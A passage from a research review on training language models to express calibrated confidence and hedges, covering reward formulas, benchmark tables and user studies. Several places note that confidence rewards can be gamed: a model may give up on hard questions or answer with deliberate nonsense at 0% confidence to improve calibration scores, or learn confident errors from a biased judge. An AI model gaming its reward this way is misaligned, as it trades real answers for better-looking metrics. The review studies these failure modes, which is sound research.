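Extra reward for being right = α − 1 + 2q

RLCR sets α to 1, so the extra reward for a correct answer is 2q. A model that states 0% confidence gets zero reward whether it is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to answer correctly. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 removes this problem. A higher α also strengthens the incentive on hard questions. Under RLCR, a model that states its confidence accurately gains only 0.03 points when its chance of being right rises from 10% to 20%, but 0.17 points when it rises from 80% to 90%. With α at 2, these gains are 0.13 and 0.27.

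The trap seems to matter in practice for models that search for information. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that searching made Qwen2.5-3B more confident in its mistakes. On factual questions it got wrong with or without search, its average confidence rose from 88% without search to 95% after training to use search. They suggest this happens because a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having results as having the answer. Running code had the opposite effect on competition math, perhaps because error messages reveal some mistakes.

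They then trained the search model with several rewards. One was a margin-separated reward, under which a right answer always earns at least 1 point and a wrong one never earns more than 0:

Right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

Wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this is RLCR with a correctness weight of 2. If they differ, a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. For example, if β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%.

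| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with the Brier term at one-third weight | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR has by far the best ECE and AUROC here, but the model lost about half of its right answers. Accurate confidence is easy to state when the model gives up on a question. If the model in Change C answered its 40 doubtful questions with nonsense and stated 0% confidence, it would lose 6 right answers, but its AUROC would rise from 0.875 to 0.935 and its Brier score would improve from 0.105 to 0.054. Its average RLCR reward would fall only from 0.495 to 0.486. A higher AUROC is therefore good evidence of better discrimination only when accuracy does not fall.

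Accuracy did not always fall. Tan and colleagues saw little or no loss with the same reward on questions answered without search. Xuan and colleagues' 7B model became slightly more accurate on the questions in the table, but its accuracy on obscure facts fell from 40.7% to 24.4%. A correctness weight above 1 is an easy precaution against such losses.

### What RLCR taught a model

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. These included both paragraphs needed to answer the question in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. Missing evidence gave the model a visible reason for doubt, which it would not have on a question about an obscure fact. The researchers therefore also tested it on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, math and common sense.

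In the table, the classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The last row uses the correctness-only model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence.

| Model or signal | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
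| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The correctness-only model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate of 37%, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer. Lowering its confidence equally on every answer, as in Change A, would have left its AUROC at 0.50. RLCR raised AUROC to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy, so the model had learned to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones more often than chance.

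General caution accounts for most of the improvement in the Brier score, which fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the RLCR model's overall accuracy would have scored about 0.24. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so RLCR may have taught the model to state information it already had rather than to detect errors it previously could not. On the other tasks, RLCR's stated confidence separated them better.

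On those tasks, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. This was less than half the ECE of correctness-only training but seven times RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one could be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks, where the model remained overconfident.

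The improvement came mainly from the reward and less from the extra reasoning about uncertainty that RLCR requires. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09.

Training on math with RLCR similarly raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67 and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged. The separate classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR on math (0.78) but a lower one on other tasks (0.55, compared with 0.60 for RLCR).

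### Training confidence without changing the answers

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used log loss without any reward for correctness, and their model still didn't learn to make deliberate mistakes. The model first writes an answer, then states its confidence from 0 to 10. Training updates only how it produces that number, so it can't learn to get a higher reward by changing the answer. This also means the training can't improve the answers.

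Log loss penalizes confident errors especially heavily. The loss for a wrong answer rises from 2.3 at 90% confidence to 4.6 at 99%, whereas the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. At 100% the log loss would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept confidence slightly above 0% and below 100% when calculating the reward.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions. Before training, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.59, while agreement among its repeated answers reached 0.82, so the model had much more information about its errors than its stated confidence conveyed. Training substantially improved the calibration of its stated confidence, including on new tasks.

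Wang and colleagues later applied the method to a Qwen3-8B model already trained for correctness. Average AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on math and from 0.64 to 0.70 on other tasks. ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.17 on math and from 0.52 to 0.24 on other tasks. Accuracy barely changed, so the better AUROC did not come from giving up on hard questions.

### How far the skill transfers

Wu and colleagues tested transfer between less similar subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B on math with the averaged reward and compared it with a copy trained only for correctness. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the averaged reward had an AUROC of 0.96 and a smoothed ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.88 and 0.22 for the copy. Its accuracy was also slightly higher.

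They then tested the trained model on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, without further training. It answered only 6% correctly. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 for the model before any of this training, so some ability to recognize doubtful answers had carried over from math. But its ECE was 0.46, and its Brier score was 0.34, whereas always stating 6% confidence would have scored about 0.05. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. The AUROC supports this claim for discrimination, but the model remained badly calibrated on SimpleQA.

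Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to reduce this overconfidence by having the model also rate its confidence r in its reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

Right answer: λ₁ × (q − r)²

Wrong answer: λ₂ × r²

The extra penalty encourages the model to understate its confidence. A lower r reduces the loss if the answer is wrong, and a lower q then keeps q close to r if the answer is right. For example, with λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.5, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 44%. The combined reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule for q, although lowering stated confidence can help a model that is still overconfident.

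The results fit this explanation. After math training, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on other tasks was 0.16 with the extra penalty and 0.20 with RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both. A Llama model's ECE was also lower with the penalty, and its AUROC was unchanged at 0.64. In these two models, the penalty mostly lowered confidence, much as in Change A. In Qwen3-8B, it also improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69 on other tasks and from 0.76 to 0.83 on math.

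### Confidence values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. If a model almost always writes "95%", training gives little information about how "30%" would score. Wang and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to training stated confidence, because models usually start out stating only a few high values.

To see how the habit persists, suppose a model chooses among three confidence values on a question it has a 30% chance of getting right. The expected reward changes with the logit of each value at this rate:

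Change per unit of logit = probability of writing the value × (its expected reward − average expected reward)

| Stated confidence | Probability of writing it | Expected Brier score | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0.63 | −0.0016 |
| 90% | 1.9% | 0.57 | +0.0012 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.21 | +0.0004 |

The accurate confidence, "30%", has by far the best score, but training reinforces "90%" almost three times as strongly because the model writes it more often. Only about 3% of groups of 32 samples would contain "30%". The model can therefore improve its reward by moving from one high number to another, which lowers expected calibration error (ECE) without teaching the model which answers are doubtful.

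RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE during training but did not raise its AUROC. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence values, which varied little throughout training. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

A model can still learn something despite a narrow habit. Across eight math benchmarks, the RLCR model's AUROC averaged 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model. On other tasks it averaged 0.69, compared with 0.66.

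Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of values through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and set a confidence target for each response:

Target = half the question's success rate + half the response's own outcome (1 or 0)

If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right answers get a confidence target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%, but the model also learns to distinguish between answers to the same question. Because 61% of the targets are 0 or 1, the researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

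| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math: AUROC | Math: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

On unfamiliar tasks, fine-tuning alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Adding reinforcement learning raised discrimination above its level before fine-tuning. Starting from CalibSFT also improved average AUROC and ECE for the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested, including Rewarding Doubt, without lowering average accuracy.

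A coarse confidence scale can limit what a model expresses. When Wang and colleagues ran RLCR with only "low", "medium" and "high" as confidence levels, AUROC on math was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when they used percentages.

Narrow habits are a particular problem for users who tolerate few errors. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measures coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of questions a system can answer, taking its most confident answers first, while no more than 5% of its answers are wrong. The model in Change C would score zero, because 10% of its "90%" answers are wrong and it never states a higher confidence to mark the safest ones. At 10% risk, its coverage would be 60%.

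Their method, CARE, rewards each stated confidence by comparing it with the model's confidence on other questions:

1. Pool 384 recent answers to different questions and sort them by confidence.
2. Find the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors among the accepted answers within a chosen limit.
3. Reward right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalize the reverse, with larger amounts further from the threshold.
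4. Repeat this for several error limits.

Further rewards encourage the model to use the whole scale and avoid repeating the same round numbers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also kept the rewards for correctness and for a good Brier score.

After math training, coverage at 5% risk on math was 42.4% for CARE and 0.8% for RLCR. The gap is partly due to the strictness of the measure, since a few errors at a model's highest stated confidence can reduce coverage to zero. The average error rate over all levels of coverage differed less, at 12.5% for CARE and 19.3% for RLCR. After training on HotpotQA, coverage at 5% risk on other tasks was 23.6% for CARE and 12.3% for RLCR.

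Greater variety alone did not produce these gains. Without the threshold rewards, coverage on math was only 16.3%, and without the reward for using the whole scale it was 20.1%. Removing the Brier reward hardly affected coverage, but only that reward ties a stated confidence of 80% to an accuracy of 80%. The threshold rewards depend on how answers compare with one another, and the variety rewards are the same for right and wrong answers. The results were less consistent in the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, where coverage at 5% risk reached only 0.7% on math and, after HotpotQA training, was lower than RLCR's on other tasks (5.0% against 7.8%).

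### When no program can grade the answer

All these methods need a verdict on each answer during training. Even with short factual answers, the verdict can be wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, for example, counted a trivia answer as correct if enough of its words matched the reference. For longer answers, developers often use another language model as the judge, and the best stated confidence is then the probability that the judge will approve. If the judge accepts every right answer and also a share ν of wrong ones, then:

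Best stated confidence = p + ν × (1 − p)

If a model has a 40% chance of being right and the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, the model gets the highest average reward by stating 52% confidence. When the judge's mistakes are random, the model's stated confidence becomes too high, but the ranking of its answers by confidence stays the same. A developer could correct the stated confidence using a sample of answers that people have checked.

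Systematic mistakes by a judge are more harmful. If the judge tends to accept well-written errors, training teaches the model to state high confidence in those errors. Reward models are biased towards confident wording, which suggests that this risk is realistic. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, partly because a judge may give credit to a hedged wrong answer.

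When a program can check the final answer of a long response, the result can provide some feedback on the earlier steps. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B divide its math solutions into steps and state a confidence for each. They combined these confidences into one number and rewarded it according to whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the confidences can hide overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though the confidence in every step is high. Taking the minimum instead gives a low number only when at least one step has low confidence.

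With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, AUROC for individual steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. The model had therefore learned something about where its solutions went wrong, although the training did not identify the wrong steps. But the method required problems whose correct final answer was known. Xuan and colleagues point out that long reports and multi-step plans may have no clear standard of correctness, or their errors may become apparent only much later. Their training does not cover such cases.

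## Hedging in words and how readers respond

Most users read sentences rather than percentages, and *Wrong with Confidence* found that released models leave most of their wrong answers unhedged. Training can easily make a model hedge more, but it is harder to make it hedge mainly the answers that are likely to be wrong, in words that readers will interpret correctly.

### The argument for hedging instead of abstaining

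Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models may never be able to separate all their right answers from their errors. If so, a model that abstains often enough to eliminate its errors will also withhold many right answers.

To estimate this cost, they simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and abstains on its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%. The cost depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

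| AUROC of the model's confidence | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Less than 5% |

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC figures for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The upper limit seems to depend on the subject. Wu and colleagues' math-trained model exceeded that range on competition problems but not on questions about obscure facts, which are the kind this argument concerns.

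A model can hedge an uncertain answer instead of abstaining or stating it plainly. Suppose it has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be right, and it can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. If it abstains on all of them, the user loses about 60 right answers. If it states them all plainly, the user gets those right answers along with about 40 confident errors. If it hedges them all, the user gets the same 100 answers, all marked as doubtful.

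Hedging all 100 answers avoids the model's dilemma partly by passing it to the reader, who still can't tell which 40 are wrong. A reader who ignores every hedged answer loses as much as if the model had abstained. But readers often know things the model does not, such as how much a mistake would matter and whether they can check the answer. Hedging is therefore most useful when it reduces the harm from wrong answers by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit from right ones, the same condition that applied to the payoffs for hedged answers.

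### Faithful to the model or to the facts

Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", which means that the wording matches the model's own uncertainty. Hedges can meet this standard without being calibrated. Researchers usually estimate the model's uncertainty from agreement among its sampled answers, so a plain answer means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and a hedged one means that it might give a different answer.

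A common score for a single claim is:

Faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − agreement|

Decisiveness is how certain the claim sounds, from 0 to 1, and agreement is the share of the other samples that don't contradict it. The table applies this to the answer "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, taking "possibly" to have a decisiveness of 0.5.

| Wording | Faithfulness if half the samples agree | Faithfulness if all the samples agree |
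|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Sydney." | 0.5 | 1 |
| "The capital is possibly Sydney." | 1 | 0.5 |

If the model answers "Sydney" every time, stating that wrong answer plainly gets a perfect score, while a hedge that would have warned the reader gets a poor one. Calibration measures how well confidence matches the facts, so the same plain answer would count as a serious error.

Yona and colleagues accept this consequence, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. They argue that faithfulness should be achievable because a model needs access only to its own uncertainty, not to the truth. They add that a model can satisfy calibration with blanket hedging, whereas faithfulness requires each hedge to fit its answer.

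Faithful hedges reflect a model's own uncertainty, so how much they would help depends on how many of its errors it is uncertain about. Huang and colleagues found that most of the confident errors in post-trained models came back repeatedly when they resampled the answer. A perfectly faithful model would state many of those errors without hedging. Faithful hedging can therefore make a model express its uncertainty more accurately but still leave some of its most misleading errors unhedged.

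### Fine-tuning hedges to match agreement

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge in this way with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It needs no answer key:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other samples that don't contradict it.
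3. Choose a hedge from a table based on how people interpret such phrases. For example, agreement between 55% and 70% becomes "likely", and agreement above 90% becomes "certain".
4. Have another model work the hedge into the sentence, or simply add it at the end.
5. Fine-tune the original model on all the hedged answers.

Using every sampled answer, not just the best one, teaches the model to add hedges without changing how often it gives each answer.

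The researchers used FUT to train OLMo2 13B on questions from PopQA. To calculate the model's score, they averaged faithfulness within ten groups of answers with similar agreement, then averaged the groups. GPT-5 judged how decisive each answer sounded. The original model scored 0.52. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and FUT raised it to 0.78. The gains were similar on two other sets of trivia questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

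Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for hedges that are unrelated to agreement. A model that never hedged would get that score, but one that added "possibly" to every answer would get about 0.75 by the same formula, because a decisiveness of 0.5 is never far from the right value. A score of 0.78 is therefore weak evidence against blanket hedging. The range of the hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", is better evidence.

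Some of these hedges would confuse readers. The model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the PopQA questions. One sampled answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us", which reads as a denial even though Michell was the model's answer.

Training also made hedging less faithful on 94 of the 932 test questions. The largest drops in faithfulness were on questions where the model's samples mostly agreed. The trained model had started to hedge answers it would have given consistently, so readers might doubt some of its most reliable answers.

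Another weakness is that the training data are fixed, so a hedge based on the model's old samples becomes out of date if later training teaches the model that fact. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, instead of using its own uncertainty.

Reinforcement learning avoids the first of these problems by sampling new answers throughout training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for stating a level of confidence in each sentence that matches the agreement among its sampled answers. They also reward correct answers and calibration against the facts. The model then predicts how faithful its stated confidence was, and when this prediction is accurate, training gives up to twice as much weight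 to the more faithful responses. A second model turns the numbers into hedges, so a developer can change the wording for different readers without retraining.

The table shows averages over ten datasets. Faithfulness here is a revised version of the score above.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
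| Prompt to reflect on confidence | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method, with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

FUT lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points, far more than in the original experiments, so the small effect on accuracy found there may not hold for other models and tasks.

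Liu and colleagues also measured how well agreement among samples predicted correctness. For Llama, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.33 before training, 0.26 after the full method and 0.20 after the simpler version of reinforcement learning. The full method made Llama's expressed confidence more faithful to this agreement than the simpler version did, but the agreement predicted correctness less accurately.

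### Training with a simulated listener

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) start from the reader's decision instead of the model's uncertainty. They had Mistral-7B write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second copy of the model, acting as the listener, decided whether to accept each response. They removed the answer from each response so that the listener would judge how confident the response sounded, not whether it was true.

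They then ranked the responses to each question and used the rankings as preference pairs for DPO:

1. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, which tie for first place
2. Right answers that it rejected
3. Wrong answers that it accepted

This captures signs of confidence that a list of hedges would miss, such as an authoritative tone or an invented personal memory. But the ranking places a doubtful wrong answer above a doubtful right one, so some pairs teach the model to prefer a mistake. The rewards for stated confidence similarly encouraged deliberate errors. Accuracy on the questions the models attempted stayed about the same, so the incentive seems to have done little harm here.

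The table shows how well the listener's probability of accepting a response separated right answers from wrong ones. The control is DPO on pairs ranked only by whether the answer is right.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC, control | AUROC, LACIE | Abstentions, before → LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1% → 25% |
| Mistral-7B chat | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 14% → 29% |
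| Llama3-8B base | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13% → 35% |
| Llama3-8B chat | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 3% → 8% |
| Llama3-70B base | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 13% → 33% |
| Llama3-70B chat | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2% → 5% |

LACIE improved discrimination in all six models, but the listener was not always necessary. The control did almost as well for Llama3-8B chat, and asking Llama3-70B chat to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.69 without training.

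The four models with the largest gains also had the largest increases in abstention, although the training data contained no abstentions. If the AUROC counts an abstention as a wrong answer that the listener rejects, part of the gain comes from answering fewer questions. The original model was much less accurate on the questions that the trained model declined, so the abstentions were not random. But abstaining also lowers recall, as does the listener's rejection of right answers. For Mistral-7B base, recall dropped from 0.76 to 0.55.

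Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested responses from Mistral-7B base on people. Five annotators on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, accepted or rejected answers to trivia questions, and the researchers excluded questions the annotators could already answer. After LACIE training, the annotators accepted 17 wrong answers, down from 32, and 30 right answers, down from 31. The benefit seen with the simulated listener therefore carried over to people, but the test was small, with five annotators and fewer than 80 responses from each model.

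### Rewriting answers after the fact

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and edit the wording of its answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) first estimate confidence in an answer, for example from agreement among 20 samples, and adjust it using questions with known answers. They then look up hedges that convey the adjusted confidence and have another model rewrite the answer using those hedges. Unlike FUT, this method is designed for calibration against the facts.

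The researchers compared the method with simply asking the model to hedge when uncertain. Three small language models acted as the readers and rated how confident each answer sounded. On a separate set of statements, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings. The table gives averages over five models, with agreement among samples as the confidence signal. The ECE averages are calculated from the results for each model.

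| Dataset | ECE: original | ECE: asked to hedge | ECE: rewritten | AUROC: original | AUROC: asked to hedge | AUROC: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Asking for hedges changed little. Rewriting cut ECE by about half but improved AUROC much less, so much of the calibration gain came from making answers sound less certain in general.

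A second version shows this more clearly. It took its confidence signal from how certain the original answer sounded, which was unrelated to correctness on SQuAD 2.0. ECE still fell from 0.32 to 0.18, but AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.49. The answers sounded more doubtful overall, but the hedges did not help readers find the wrong ones. Change A in the worked example had the same effect, with confidence given in numbers instead of words.

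Rewriting answers to use a fixed list of hedges gives developers more control over wording than letting the model choose its own. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedges varies by task, while a fixed list gives each phrase roughly the same meaning everywhere.

### What people do with a hedge

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how hedges affect people's decisions. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and GPT-4.1 has to find it among 24 similar ones and place it. The person can't see the board, so they have to judge from the model's message whether it chose the right piece.

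The researchers recruited 210 adults in the UK through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Participants read recorded exchanges and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the model to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
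|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because participants could compare it with the piece they had asked for.

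In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% among participants who saw the same descriptions without hedges. With these hedges, participants distinguished right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board.

No deployed model could place hedges this way, because doing so requires knowing in advance which moves are wrong. The fourth version therefore hedged moves when GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. In this study, that signal barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones. Of the 42 moves it marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Readers accepted the 13 right moves it marked 49% of the time with the hedge and 87% of the time without it. The researchers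 did not test this difference for statistical significance, and it rests on few moves, but it suggests that readers take a hedge seriously even when it is misplaced.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from blanket hedging. The table assumes that readers accept 87% of right answers without a hedge and 49% with one, and 59% of wrong answers without a hedge and 34% with one. It applies these rates to the 100 answers in the worked example, 60 of which are right. In Change C, the model could identify 40 doubtful answers, 34 of them wrong.

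| Hedging policy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 52 | 24 | 69% |
| Hedge every answer | 29 | 14 | 68% |
| Hedge the 40 doubtful answers in Change C | 50 | 15 | 77% |
| Hedge only the wrong answers | 52 | 14 | 79% |

With blanket hedging, readers avoid accepting 10 wrong answers but also turn down 23 right ones, and the answers they do accept are no more reliable than before. Hedging the doubtful answers in Change C prevents readers from accepting almost as many wrong answers, and they turn down only about 2 right ones. A developer who counted only the wrong answers that readers accepted would see little difference between the two policies.

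The estimate combines rates from different moves and different groups of participants, and Poelitz and colleagues did not test blanket hedging itself. Readers who saw the same hedge on every answer might learn to ignore it, and would then accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Participants could also ask the model to verify its move, so turning down a right answer doesn't always mean losing it. A needless hedge may then only add the time it takes to check.

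## How released models behave when errors are costly

Most of the experiments so far trained a small model with one method and compared it with a control. Released models have been through several kinds of training, and most users can influence them only through the prompt. Researchers can still check whether these models hedge or abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and whether they do so more often when a mistake has worse consequences.

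### Unprompted hedges

The simplest test is to ask factual questions without mentioning uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, five open-weight models answered 142 questions, each in a complete version and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge.

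| Version of the question | Share of answers that were wrong | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.1% | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Key detail missing | 52.0% | 16.4% | 27.3% |

Across both versions, the models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% to 83% depending on the model. They hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but hedging was only a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

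When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. In the other 471 answers, they had to guess what the question referred to, and only 27 of these stated the assumption or noted the missing context.

The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. But the models left 78% of their wrong answers unhedged even when the questions were complete, so the incomplete questions don't explain the result.

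### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A user can also tell a model how heavily errors are penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 frontier models on grade-school math, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompt let the models abstain and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty.

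Rarely abstaining can be sensible at the lower penalties. A model that is right 90% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are wrong should answer everything when the penalty is 1 or 5, because answering breaks even at 50% and 83% accuracy. With a penalty of 100, the break-even accuracy is 99%, and answering everything loses an average of 9.1 points per question. The models almost never abstained even at that penalty, which is strong evidence that they were not adjusting to the stakes. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others.

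Kalai and colleagues found that four newer models responded more. They added a scoring rule to each of 4,326 short factual questions, with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. A model that always abstained would score zero. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the models' scores at the two higher penalties.

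| Model | Penalty 1, rule unstated → stated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 → 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 → 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 → 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at a penalty of 1. At the higher penalties they still answered too often, and all of them would have scored better by never answering.

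The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, and either difference could explain why only one found a clear response. The wording of the rule is a less likely cause, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small test that stated penalties instead of credit for abstaining. Models may be better at detecting gaps in their knowledge of obscure facts than mistakes in their reasoning, but neither study tested this.

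Kalai and colleagues also ran two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions, with and without an instruction never to abstain:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

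When given only the question, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 and got only about 6 of them (9%) right. Most of the questions it had declined were therefore ones it would have got wrong, which is good evidence of discrimination in a released model. However, when both models were given only the question, GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy over all questions than o4-mini, which made almost four times as many errors.

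### Permission to abstain and the size of the threshold

A model may abstain more after reading a scoring rule merely because the rule mentions abstaining. Moon separated this effect from the effect of the threshold in 12 open checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from three training stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the released model) in each of four model families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

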